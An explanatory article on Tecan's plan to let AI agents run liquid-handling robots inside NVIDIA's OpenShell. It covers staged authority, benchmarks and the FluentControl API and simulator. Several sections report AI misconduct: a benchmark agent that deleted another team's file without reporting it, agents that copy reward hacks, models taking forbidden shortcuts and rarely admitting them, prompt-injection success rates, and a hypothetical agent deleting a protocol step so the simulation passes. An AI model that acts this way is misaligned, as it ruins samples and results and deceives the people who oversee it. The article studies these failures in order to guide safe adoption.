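# AI agents running Tecan laboratory robots under NVIDIA's OpenShell

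## What Tecan announced

On 2 December 2026 the Swiss laboratory robot maker Tecan announced that AI agents can plan, simulate and execute laboratory protocols on its machines. The agents run inside OpenShell, open-source software from the chip company NVIDIA that limits what an agent can reach on a computer and a network. Tecan described this as the next step in a collaboration with NVIDIA made public in March. The agents that came out of that collaboration in the summer monitored instruments and warned people, and Tecan says agents can now also operate the instruments.

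Tecan was founded in 1980 and is based in Männedorf, on Lake Zurich. It employs about 3,000 people and had sales of 883 million Swiss francs in 2025, partly from instruments and components that partner companies distribute. According to *How Tecan uses NVIDIA’s BioNeMo Agent Toolkit to flag lab risks* (Buntz, 2026), Tecan regards its Sampler 500 series of 1985 as the first fully automated workstation for pipetting, the measured transfer of small amounts of liquid. The Genesis, Freedom EVO and Fluent platforms followed between 1995 and 2015. Tecan markets a newer platform, Veya, to laboratories of all sizes.

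### Robots, protocols and agents

All of these machines are liquid handlers, robots that move measured volumes of liquid between tubes and plates. A plate is a plastic tray of small wells, commonly 96 or 384, that each serve as a test tube. The robot's arm picks up a disposable tip, draws in a few microlitres (thousandths of a millilitre), moves to the correct well and releases the liquid. Much of bench biology consists of repeating these steps hundreds of times.

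A protocol is the ordered steps of a laboratory procedure, with volumes, timings and labware (tubes, plates and tips). To dilute a sample tenfold at each step along a row of eight wells, the robot puts 90 microlitres of buffer in each well, adds 10 microlitres of sample to the first, mixes, moves 10 microlitres of the mixture to the second, and so on down the row. Someone has to specify all of this in advance, including when to change the tip. A wrong volume in the first well affects the other seven, and the plate will still look normal. Buntz notes that Tecan's platforms automated the workflow but left the scientist to write the method, validate it and work out what went wrong. Tecan now says that agents can do part of that work.

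An agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses actions, calls tools and acts on the results. A tool is any software the agent can call, such as a database search or a command that starts a robot. NVIDIA's examples of what agents do include reading files, writing and running code, and executing workflows across a company's systems. An ordinary script for a liquid handler repeats the same moves each time it runs. An agent may choose different steps when it receives the same request twice, and text it reads while working, such as an error message, can change what it does next. A laboratory might want an agent for this flexibility, but might hesitate for the same reason to connect one to a robot holding patient samples.

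Tecan also writes about "closed-loop" automation, in which software uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. For example, to find the salt concentration at which an enzyme works fastest, software picks eight concentrations, the robot prepares them, and a plate reader measures the reaction. The software then picks eight more concentrations around the best result. Marco Ravot-Licheri, head of digital in Tecan's life sciences business, explained the appeal in European Biotechnology's *The emergence of agentic AI in lab automation*. He said that coming up with ideas used to be the bottleneck, but designing proteins and making hypotheses has become easy, and somebody still has to test them. He expects work over the coming decade to focus on making the tests easier and feeding their results back to the AI.

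A laboratory can use agents without running a closed loop. For example, a scientist might ask an agent for one protocol, then look at the results herself and decide what to do next. In the December release, Tecan calls the new capability a decisive step toward making closed loops a day-to-day reality, which is a weaker claim than saying they already run.

A runtime is the software environment in which another program runs. It starts the program and can control its access to the computer's files, memory and network connections, which makes it a natural place to enforce rules. An instruction in an agent's prompt works only as long as the language model follows it, whereas separate software can refuse a connection whatever the model has written. NVIDIA describes OpenShell as a runtime that denies access by default, grants permissions for a declared task, and enforces them outside the agent's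 own process.

In *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, Barkley (2026) reported that OpenShell was less than a year old on 10 November and that hundreds of organisations had used it. On the same day, NVIDIA donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source infrastructure software. CNCF (2026) accepted it as a "Sandbox" project, the foundation's label for experimental projects not yet widely tested in production. (The label is unrelated to the sandboxes in which OpenShell runs agents.) Adoption has been quick, but OpenShell does not yet have the long record that a clinical laboratory would normally want from safety software.

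Other companies with an interest in physical machines have also adopted OpenShell. On 1 December, the day before Tecan's release, NVIDIA named Rockwell Automation, which makes factory control systems, and the robotics company Skild AI among the adopters.

### The claim and the four controls

Tecan says that agents can "plan, simulate and execute" protocols but doesn't define these terms. On a plain reading, planning turns a request into ordered steps with volumes and labware, simulating runs those steps in software before any liquid moves, and executing runs them on the instrument. Tecan does not say whether a simulation has to succeed before a real run can start, or whether a person has to approve the run. The closest it comes is a remark by Hal Wehrenberg, its vice president for global services and digital innovation, that laboratory managers "remain actively involved", which could mean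 that they approve every run or only that they review the log afterwards.

OpenShell's part is clearer. Tecan lists four controls:

- Agents run in a contained environment, so that a misbehaving agent has limited reach into the rest of the computer.
- The credentials for laboratory systems, meaning the passwords and keys, are under secure management. Tecan gives no detail on the method.
- Outbound connections can go only to approved destinations. An agent should not be able to send unpublished results to an address that nobody approved.
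- An audit log holds every access request, including the ones that OpenShell blocked.

All four concern computers and networks. None of them would stop an agent with a valid credential and an approved connection to a liquid handler from requesting ten times too much reagent. Tecan calls OpenShell an "additional layer" of security, which implies that there are others. Some of those may well check what the robot is about to do, but Tecan does not describe them in the release.

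Tecan writes that its work with NVIDIA makes every agent decision auditable, but the item on its list is a log of access requests, and a decision involves more than requesting access. An entry might show that an agent contacted the liquid handler's server at two o'clock and that OpenShell allowed the connection. Somebody investigating a ruined plate would want to know why the agent chose 10 microlitres when the sample needed 12, and an access log need not include that reason.

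### From watching instruments to running them

Buntz reports that Tecan and NVIDIA met in February 2026 at the SLAS conference on laboratory automation and screening in Boston. Stacie Calad-Thomson, who works on business development for pharmaceutical laboratories at NVIDIA, recalled that when the companies met again a week later, Tecan's team was already integrating some of NVIDIA's tools.

The announcement concerned Introspect, Tecan's cloud service for monitoring and analysing its instruments. Bradley writes in *Tecan Brings Agentic AI to Introspect Platform with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* that, before agents were added, Introspect collected data from Fluent, Freedom EVO and Veya machines. It showed how busy they were, how many errors they had and how many consumables they used, and alerted a user's phone when a machine needed attention. Tecan had rebuilt the underlying software in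 2025 with AI in mind, and Ravot-Licheri credits that rebuild for the speed of the work that followed.

On 17 March Tecan (2026) announced the collaboration, which has three strands. Agentic AI Introspect would use NVIDIA's Nemotron language models to raise laboratory productivity. Discovery Introspect would combine the same models with CUDA-X, NVIDIA's libraries for fast computation on its chips, to speed up discoveries. Physical AI, a longer-term strand, would use Cosmos, a family of NVIDIA models that predict how physical scenes change, in a next generation of instruments. None of the three explicitly includes an agent that runs protocols on today's liquid handlers. Such an agent has elements of both Agentic AI Introspect and Physical AI, but Tecan did not assign it to either in December, and the release it published that month still describes advances in physical AI as yet to come.

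The first product came on 24 June, when Tecan (2026) added agents to Introspect and opened early access for pharmaceutical, biotechnology and clinical laboratories. The agents used the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit, which NVIDIA had released a day earlier to let agents call its life-science models and libraries. They looked for patterns behind past errors and warned of conditions that might cause new ones, and the scientist decided how to respond. In Scientist Live's *Q&A*, an undated interview after the launch, Ravot-Licheri said that laboratories were already using the agents and that Tecan planned to offer them to every Introspect customer in the following months.

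OpenShell was already available to Tecan by then, since NVIDIA listed it as the part of the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit that provides a controlled environment for execution. Tecan's June release has a paragraph on guardrails for agents but does not mention OpenShell, so it is unclear whether the Introspect agents ran inside it. The December announcement was therefore new more for what Tecan proposed to run under OpenShell than for the security software itself.

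In an interview that Buntz published on 14 July, Ravot-Licheri said, "We're not yet controlling the instrument." Data flowed only from the instrument to the cloud. It consisted of counts of movements and errors, along with the room's temperature, humidity and pressure. Calad-Thomson said agents might take actions in the future, and gave the harmless example of lowering the window blinds when afternoon sun warmed an instrument. Twenty weeks later, Tecan announced agents that execute protocols.

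That is a short time to go from reading an instrument's data to operating it, but there are at least two innocent explanations. Ravot-Licheri was talking about Introspect, and control may run through other software. Liquid handlers have always needed a program to drive them, and an agent that can call such a program doesn't need to go through a cloud monitoring service. Alternatively, the December capability may be an early version that works on a few machines under Tecan's supervision. The release fits either explanation, so a laboratory's existing Introspect subscription may not include control of its instruments.

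### Details missing from the release

Anyone who has to install such a system, or approve one, will look through the release for several things that are not in it.

Tecan does not name the language model that controls the instruments. Nemotron is a reasonable guess, since Ravot-Licheri told Buntz that Tecan uses it for the Introspect agents. But NVIDIA says OpenShell can run agents on open or closed models, so customers might be able to choose the model themselves. The choice matters because two models may produce different plans for the same protocol, so a laboratory that tests one learns only a little about the other.

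Tecan also does not specify which instruments it means, referring only to "Tecan automation systems". Introspect collects data from three platforms, but agents may not be able to operate all of them, because a machine that sends out error counts may have no suitable way to take commands from an agent.

The most serious gap, at least for an engineer, is the software interface between the agent and the robot. This program turns the agent's calls into instrument commands, and its design determines how much the agent can do. If the interface offers only a list of protocols that scientists have already validated, the worst an agent can do is start the wrong one or start it at the wrong time. If it accepts any volume and any position on the deck, the agent can make every mistake a new technician can. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduced a shared specification for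 this layer in August, as a research preview, for agents that operate liquid handlers, microscopes and other devices. Tecan doesn't mention this or any other specification.

Tecan also names no customer for agentic control and gives no price or date of availability. The early access it opened in June was for Introspect. Wehrenberg says that agentic control is "now a reality", but the release also says that the work lays a foundation for laboratories to adopt autonomous workflows, so it is unclear whether laboratories can order anything yet.

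Tecan also reports no test results, such as how many protocols agents have run, how many failed, or how the agents' protocols compared with ones a scientist wrote for the same job. It had at least shown a demonstration of the Introspect agents that included error rates.

The release links to Tecan's page on agentic AI in laboratory automation and to an NVIDIA blog post on healthcare. A laboratory considering the system could start with those two pages, then ask Tecan about anything they don't cover, beginning with the interface.

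## Deciding how much the agent may do

A laboratory can get some use out of an agent without letting it control a liquid handler. An agent can have four levels of authority: reading the instrument's data, recommending an action to a person, simulating a protocol, and running one. A mistake can do more damage at each successive level. These levels are an illustration, not Tecan's own scheme, but Tecan has announced something at every level. Its Introspect agents read and recommend, and in December it said that agents can also simulate and run protocols.

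| Level | What the agent may do | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Collect and summarise error counts, temperatures and run histories | A false or missing warning, and the time of whoever follows it up |
| Recommending | Propose an action that a person accepts or rejects | A pointless repair or a delayed run, while the real fault continues |
| Simulating | Write a protocol and try it in software | Computing time, and false confidence in a protocol that fails with real liquid |
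| Running | Start or change work on the instrument | Reagents, samples, damage to the machine, or wrong results that look right |

Wrong results that look right are the worst of these, because they are much harder to notice than the robot's arm hitting a rack. If every well receives a fifth less enzyme than it should, the plate reader still produces 96 plausible numbers, and somebody may act on them.

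The harm from a mistake also depends on what is on the deck. Losing a tube of coloured water does no harm, but a biopsy may be impossible to replace. So a laboratory could let the same agent run protocols on coloured water but only make recommendations about patient samples.

### Reading and recommending

Scientists set up the Introspect agents in plain language, Ravot-Licheri told Scientist Live. An Error Diagnosis agent searches for correlations with past errors. If errors rose with temperature, for example, an Error Prevention agent can then monitor the temperature.

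Buntz describes a Tecan demonstration of this. Introspect analysed 28 days of data from a fleet of instruments, in which liquid-level detection errors associated with next-generation sequencing (DNA-reading) runs had risen by 34%. A liquid handler has to find the surface of a liquid before drawing it up, typically by sensing a change in electrical capacitance or air pressure at the tip, and a detection error means that it failed to find the surface. The agent identified the affected instruments and found a link with temperature. The error rate was 82% at temperatures above 24 °C and 7% at temperatures below 22 °C.

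That is a large difference, but it comes from an example that a vendor chose to demonstrate its product. Buntz doesn't give the number of runs, so the 82% could be 9 out of 11 or 820 out of 1,000. He also doesn't say whether the rate counts whole runs or single attempts to find the liquid, or whether the data came from a working laboratory.

Even if it came from thousands of runs, the finding would be a correlation. If the room is warmest in the afternoon, the samples from warm runs may also have stood longer and partly evaporated, or a different technician may have loaded them. Most of the warm readings may also come from one instrument that sits beside a window and has a worn sensor. Any of these would produce the same pattern, and cooling the room might reduce the evaporation but would not fix the other problems.

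Another problem is that the agent scans many parameters for a link with errors, and some links will turn up by chance. If it checks 20 unrelated parameters, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A search for correlations can only suggest where to look for a cause, although Ravot-Licheri told Scientist Live that the agents find the "root causes" of errors.

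To find out whether temperature is the cause, the laboratory has to vary it deliberately. It could test one instrument over 20 working days, holding the room at 25 °C on ten days chosen at random and at 21 °C on the other ten. Each day it would run the same protocol at the same hour with the same batch of liquid. If heat causes the errors at roughly the rates in the demonstration, about eight of the warm runs and one of the cool runs should fail. A difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such tests. Water would be adequate for most of the testing, but the laboratory should include some of the real reagents, since they may foam or evaporate differently.

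Few laboratories will do this for every alert, and they don't need to. Turning down the thermostat costs little and is easy to reverse, so a correlation is enough to justify trying it. Replacing a pump or discarding a batch of reagent needs better evidence. According to Bradley's summary, the new Introspect automatically generates recommended actions for a human to review. The reviewer mainly has to notice which of them need that better evidence.

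### The BioNeMo Agent Toolkit and its benchmark

Tecan built these agents with NVIDIA's BioNeMo Agent Toolkit. According to Bradley, who cites NVIDIA's technical blog, the toolkit raised agents' task completion rate from 57.1% to 100%.

When NVIDIA (2026) launched the toolkit, it listed tasks such as predicting protein structures, screening possible drug molecules and analysing genomes, which all happen inside a computer and have little to do with robots. The toolkit's "skills" are written guides to NVIDIA's biology models, covering what each model is for, how to format a request, what result to expect and how the call can fail. Without a skill, a general-purpose agent may identify the need to fold a protein but not which model to call or how to call it.

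NVIDIA's *Build an AI Scientist for Life Science Discovery* compares the same agent with and without the skills, using OpenAI's Codex program with the model GPT-5.5. NVIDIA split each task into steps and measured how many steps the agent got right per token (piece of text) it used. The skills roughly doubled that ratio. The post's text does not state how many tasks there were or how many times the agent attempted each.

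Four out of seven is 57.1%, so the test may have had as few as seven tasks, although 8 out of 14 or 12 out of 21 would also fit. Seven successes out of seven would be weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails a third of the time still has about a 6% chance of completing all seven. In another post, about running the toolkit in Anthropic's Claude Science, NVIDIA reports an improvement from 60% to 100% on internal benchmarks. The two starting figures may come from different tests.

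A larger test, K-Dense's *Benchmarking NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit Skills for NIM microservices*, tried ten of NVIDIA's skills on three Claude models in about 830 runs. K-Dense itself sells skills for scientific agents. A run counted as a success if the agent called the right service and got back a valid file. The strongest model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 90% of runs without the skills and 96% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 78% to 100%, and the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, from 38% to 86%.

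K-Dense also found that the skills did not affect scientific accuracy once an agent had made a valid call, because the same NVIDIA model did the calculation either way. But the skills did help the weaker models detect faulty input. Haiku detected a malformed DNA sequence in three of five runs without a skill and in all five with one.

A laboratory could write a similar guide to its own liquid handler, which would probably help an agent send well-formed commands. But a well-formed command can still specify the wrong volume, and neither benchmark measured that kind of error.

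### Simulating and running

Simulation is the cheapest way to catch such a mistake, but it can only catch problems it was built to model. Software that tracks volumes and positions will find a well that overflows, but may pass a protocol that mixes a thick liquid too briefly or lets an enzyme warm up for an hour. Agents have been designing experiments for real robots for some time, so there is some evidence of which mistakes such checks miss.

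In 2023 Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, a system in which a language model planned chemical reactions and carried them out using laboratory robots. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a later and far larger experiment. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to an automated laboratory that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston. They wanted to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins without living cells, by adding DNA to a mixture of cell extract, salts, sugars and other ingredients. A great many mixtures are possible, and small changes can matter.

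The experiment was a closed loop with six rounds. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells, each plate holding 78 different mixtures in four copies along with controls. A program checked every design against rules on layout, available reagents and permitted volumes. The robots then prepared the plates, usually left them for about 20 hours at 30 °C, and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each well had made. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. In six months the laboratory ran 480 of these plates, with about 29,500 mixtures. (OpenAI's totals of 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures cover all the work in the project.)

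The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. The $698 figure comes from the earlier team's paper, and Smith and colleagues did not prepare that recipe alongside their own. The $422 figure comes from tests that people ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes after the robots had found the candidate mixtures.

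The experiment also had no comparison group in which scientists or a conventional optimisation program chose the mixtures, so it shows that GPT-5 could do the job, but not that it did better than another method would have. The biggest gain came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper with the rival recipe. They had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5.

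Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their paper records a good deal more:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols. GPT-5 chose what went into each well, and had no say in how the machines put it there.
- When copies of the same mixture gave very different results in the first round, people tested the reagents by hand and changed several stock solutions. The typical variation within a plate fell from over 40% in the early results to 17%.
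- People bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested.
- They changed the DNA and the way they made the cell extract halfway through.

OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that protocol improvements and reagent handling required human oversight, and that the result covers one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried one of the better mixtures on twelve other proteins, six were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory stain.

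The failures are as useful as the result for deciding how much authority to give an agent. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with more than the permitted 20 microlitres. In the other, it divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, and every well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein.

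Two plates in 480 is 0.4%, and with so few events the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. Both plates had passed the automatic check, and the researchers tightened its rule on buffer afterwards. The error on the glucose plate was easy to find because the plate produced nothing. If GPT-5 had got one ingredient wrong by 20%, the result would have looked like another mediocre mixture among thousands. An error like that does little harm in a search for better recipes, because the team retests the best ones anyway, but a diagnostic laboratory doesn't retest most of its samples.

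Smith and colleagues also had another language model act as a senior scientist and grade the designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from high-graded and low-graded designs alike, so the grades gave no clear guidance. A laboratory that plans to have one model approve another's protocols should first check whether the approvals predict experimental results.

GPT-5 therefore had considerable freedom over the chemistry and almost none over the robots. Tecan claimed in December that its agents go further in one respect, by planning the protocols themselves. The Ginkgo results are good evidence for letting an agent fill in values within limits people set, but much weaker evidence for letting it write the robot's moves.

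### The choice of model

All of this used one model, and models differ enormously in whether they do a job properly or only appear to. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

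| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences between models may mean little, since Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be noise, and models from the same company also differ widely.

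The scores don't translate directly into pipetting errors, but the same habit could appear in a laboratory. If a mixing step triggers a warning, an agent asked to produce a protocol that simulates without warnings could delete that step. The simulation would then pass, but the robot wouldn't mix the samples.

These results are particularly relevant to Tecan because its Introspect agents use NVIDIA's Nemotron models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open models from NVIDIA among the worst in the cheating test. Faisal adds that Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did badly against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The attack success rate was 94.3%, apparently the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts worked. Gray Swan is developing further tests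 with NVIDIA, so it had no obvious motive to make NVIDIA look bad. Tecan hasn't said which version of Nemotron it uses.

Even a model with a low score may behave worse when it works alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built from six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped little, and most agents still copied it. The rule "any protocol that passes simulation may run" is much like the one these agents were given. If several agents share a library of past protocols, the laboratory should remove the bad ones, since marking them as failures may not be enough.

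Asking the agent whether it did the job properly is no substitute for checking. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in a set of computer security tests took forbidden shortcuts. When asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models acknowledged less than half the time that taking them was wrong. The British government's AI Security Institute ran the tests and used another language model to spot the cheating. It treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

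### Evidence for each step up

Before an agent that reads data starts to recommend actions, the laboratory can test it on past runs. It gives the agent old records with the last month removed, asks which of that month's runs were likely to fail, and compares the answers with what happened. It should count false alarms as well as hits, because people would soon stop reading warnings that were mostly false. For example, if 50 of 1,000 runs failed and the agent flagged 40 of them along with a tenth of the 950 good runs, 95 of its 135 warnings would be false.

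Moving the agent from recommending to simulating requires the least evidence, if the simulator isn't connected to a real instrument. The laboratory should look at how often scientists accepted the agent's recommendations and how often the accepted ones worked. A poor record is a reason not to spend people's time reviewing the agent's protocols, but it doesn't endanger samples, so a laboratory in a hurry could reasonably let the agent do both from the start.

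Letting the agent run the robot requires far more checking than letting it simulate. A sensible start is to have the agent write protocols for jobs the laboratory already does well, and have a scientist compare them with the existing protocols without knowing which ones the agent wrote. Protocols that pass can then be run with dye, so that a plate reader can measure how much liquid each well received. After that, the agent can use real reagents, with a person approving each run.

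The number of test runs the agent should complete without a serious error depends on the error rate the laboratory can tolerate. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% shows that after n runs without a serious error, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Thirty such runs only rule out rates above about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300, and those runs have to resemble the work the agent will do later. The count should start again when the laboratory changes the model.

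Permission to run the robot can itself come in stages. The agent might first only start protocols that scientists have validated, then choose volumes within fixed limits, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo, and finally write new protocols. A research laboratory with cheap reagents could work through all three stages in a few months. For patient samples, the current evidence seems to support stopping at the first stage, with a person approving each run, because even 300 runs without an error can't rule out an error rate that would harm somebody in a laboratory handling thousands of samples a week.

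## Taking a protocol from request to real run

Suppose a scientist asks an agent to make a twofold serial dilution of eight samples on a 96-well plate. The request has to become a plan and then commands for the instrument. After a simulation and a person's approval, the robot can run the commands and return data. Tecan hasn't disclosed how its December system handles any of these steps, but it has published manuals for the software that controls its robots. A laboratory could build most of this process from those manuals, though Tecan's own agents may work differently.

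### The request and the plan

The scientist's message might be a single line, such as "dilute these eight samples twofold across the plate", which omits details an experienced technician would fill in without thinking. An agent has to determine the volumes, the diluent, the number of tips and what to do with leftover liquid. It should ask about anything it can't find in the laboratory's documents. For example, it shouldn't guess the diluent, because pure water can burst cells that would survive in a salt buffer.

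A 96-well plate has eight rows and twelve columns, so each sample gets a row. In a correct plan, each well of column 1 starts with 200 µL of sample, already added by a technician. The robot adds 100 µL of diluent to every well in columns 2 to 12. It then moves 100 µL from column 1 to column 2, mixes, and repeats this from each column to the next until it reaches column 12, which makes eleven transfers. Finally, it discards 100 µL from column 12 so that every well ends with 100 µL.

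Each transfer halves the concentration, so column n ends at 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the starting concentration, and column 12 at 1/2048. The run needs 11 columns × 8 wells × 100 µL, or 8.8 mL, of diluent. The technician has to load more than that, because the tips can't reach the last of the liquid in the trough (the "dead volume").

An arm with eight pipetting channels can fill or empty a whole column at once. If it takes fresh tips for each of the eleven transfers, it uses 88, and adding the diluent takes another eight. The tips from the last transfer can also remove the excess from column 12, which keeps the total at 96. That uses every tip in a standard box, so a careful technician would load a second box.

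### Turning the plan into commands

Setting up an experiment on a laboratory robot is slow, according to *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). PNNL built an agent system, AutoLabs, to translate a scientist's goals into the language of the lab's robot.

On Tecan's Fluent, the agent would have to translate the plan for FluentControl, the program that runs the instrument from a Windows PC. Tecan's *FluentControl Application Software Manual* (2023) explains the program's main parts. The worktable is a three-dimensional model of the robot's deck and everything on it. A script is a list of commands, such as picking up tips or drawing up liquid. A liquid class sets how the robot handles a particular liquid, including how it finds the liquid's surface. A method consists of one or more scripts that share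 a worktable, and operators normally run a protocol as a method.

FluentControl also has an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that other programs can call. Through it, an outside program can list, start, pause and stop methods, read and set their variables, and respond to errors. It gives an agent three ways to carry out the dilution, with increasing freedom:

- **Start an existing method.** Scientists write the dilution in advance, and the agent starts it and perhaps sets a variable such as the number of samples.
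- **Send commands to a running method.** The script contains a command that opens an "execution channel", through which the agent sends its own instructions for pipetting or moving plates.
- **Send a "generic command".** This is a block of XML code, sent through the same channel, for actions that the API doesn't otherwise cover. Tecan doesn't document the format and warns that a command may stop working after a software update.

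A channel opens only if a script contains the command for it. A laboratory that wants its agent to start only validated protocols can leave that command out of its methods, which is a simple and fairly strong restriction.

UniteLabs' *Connect & Run a Method* shows these calls in practice. The company sells software that connects laboratory instruments, and its FluentControl connector can start a method and then stream commands into it. The program first checks that no channel is still open from an earlier run. It then fetches the list of methods, prepares one by its exact name and starts it. FluentControl takes a few seconds to open the channel and doesn't signal when it is ready, so the program has to wait or keep checking. At the end, the program must close the channel before the method. If it closes the method first, the channel stays open with nothing attached to it, and somebody has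 to restart FluentControl by hand.

A developer can put the whole sequence into ordinary code and give the agent one tool, perhaps called "run dilution", that performs the steps in the right order every time. The language model then doesn't need to generate the steps itself.

Tecan's *ReadMe FluentControl 3.9* (August 2026) introduces version 3 of the API, which can also start the scheduled workflows that Tecan calls processes. Version 3 drops COM, an older Windows mechanism that lets one program call another, so the PowerShell example in the 2023 manual probably won't work with it. Tecan's normal customer support doesn't cover the API, and the manual refers developers to their sales contact.

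An agent that can operate a computer screen might be able to click through FluentControl as a person does, without using an API. If it did so over Microsoft's Remote Desktop, Tecan wouldn't investigate any crashes that Remote Desktop caused. Tecan hasn't tested FluentControl with Remote Desktop and receives occasional reports of problems.

Tecan's other liquid handlers need different software. Veya runs on vControl. Tecan's *vControl Application Software Manual* (2024) has chapters on an API with execution channels and on a simulation mode, much like those for FluentControl. The older Freedom EVO uses Freedom EVOware. Synthace's *Run an execution on a Tecan Freedom EVO* describes one way to send it a protocol from other software. Synthace, which makes software for planning experiments, converts the plan into a script, and EVOware then runs it. Outside software could already control the Freedom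 EVO in 2007, when Agilent published its *Tecan Freedom EVO Device Driver User Guide*.

SiLA 2 is one of two common standards that could in principle replace such custom connections. It lets laboratory instruments and software from different makers exchange commands. According to Tecan's brochure *FluentControl*, the program can control any SiLA-ready device with its default driver. That helps FluentControl send commands to an incubator, for example, but an agent needs to send commands to FluentControl, and for that Tecan documents its own API.

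The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for how agents call other software's tools. Tecan's list of changes in FluentControl 3.9 doesn't include MCP, but a developer could still write a small MCP server, a program that offers a few of the API's functions to the agent as tools. An agent that only has tools for listing methods and starting a dilution can't rewrite a script.

It is unknown whether the December agents use any of this. The new API came out less than four months before the announcement, which suggests they might, but Tecan hasn't connected the two.

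### What a simulation can find

FluentControl checks a protocol in two ways before any liquid moves. The "context check" examines a script each time somebody edits it, marks faulty commands in red and prevents the script from running while they remain. The 3D simulator then runs the protocol on a model of the instrument. It needs no licence or robot, so an agent can test protocols on a separate computer not connected to the real machine.

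During a run, a component called PathFinder plans the arms' movements. It surrounds every object with an invisible box and looks for a path on which no boxes overlap. If it can't find a path, it stops and warns the user.

For the dilution, these checks would find some problems and miss others:

| Problem | Would simulation show it? |
|---|---|
| The worktable has no trough for the diluent | Yes, as missing labware |
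| The worktable has 48 tips and the protocol needs 96 | Yes, the simulated robot runs out |
| A tall rack blocks an arm's way to the plate | Yes, if pathfinding is switched on |
| The tip holder would hit the rim of a tall tube on the way down | Not reliably |
| The real tip box is missing three tips | No |
| The trough contains the wrong buffer | No |
| A clot blocks a tip | No |
| Liquid evaporates from the outer wells | No |

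The tall tube is a problem because PathFinder controls an arm only until the arm is above its target. The pipetting commands control the descent, which PathFinder doesn't check for collisions. The same applies to the gripper's final approach when it puts down a plate. Tecan asks users to confirm that every movement is physically possible.

As the missing tips show, the simulator works from a worktable model that may not match the deck. When a user starts a script with the fresh-tips option, FluentControl assumes that the box is full. Tecan also lists a known issue in version 3.9 that affects automatic tip handling with one type of box. When the tips run out, the run aborts without letting anyone load more and continue. If that happened at column 9, the technician couldn't simply start again, because half of each sample would already have left column 1.

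Even with the right liquids and a full box of tips, a real transfer of 100 µL isn't exact, as it is in simulation. Suppose the tips deliver 98 µL every time. Each step then multiplies the concentration by 98/198 instead of 1/2, and after eleven steps column 12 is about 11% weaker than the simulated result, which is 1/2048 of the starting concentration.

A simulation may also succeed without checking everything. FluentControl's fast mode can skip pathfinding and timers, and without pathfinding the simulation can't detect a blocked path. If the user selects the wrong instrument configuration, the simulator models a different robot. Tecan strongly recommends choosing the configuration file with the instrument's serial number, which users can copy to another computer.

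In a script with branches, the context check covers only the branch selected by the variables' default values and marks the rest in yellow as unchecked. For example, a dilution method might default to eight samples and have a separate branch for a second plate. If the agent sets the number to 16 and the method takes that branch, the robot will run commands that FluentControl may never have checked. Tecan tells users to change the variables temporarily until they have checked every branch. An agent could do this tedious work well.

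Commands sent through an execution channel are harder to check, because they aren't in the script when FluentControl examines it. The laboratory could first connect the agent to a simulated instrument, save all the agent's commands, and then send the same list to the real instrument. If the agent composes the commands again for the real run, they may differ from the ones tested in simulation.

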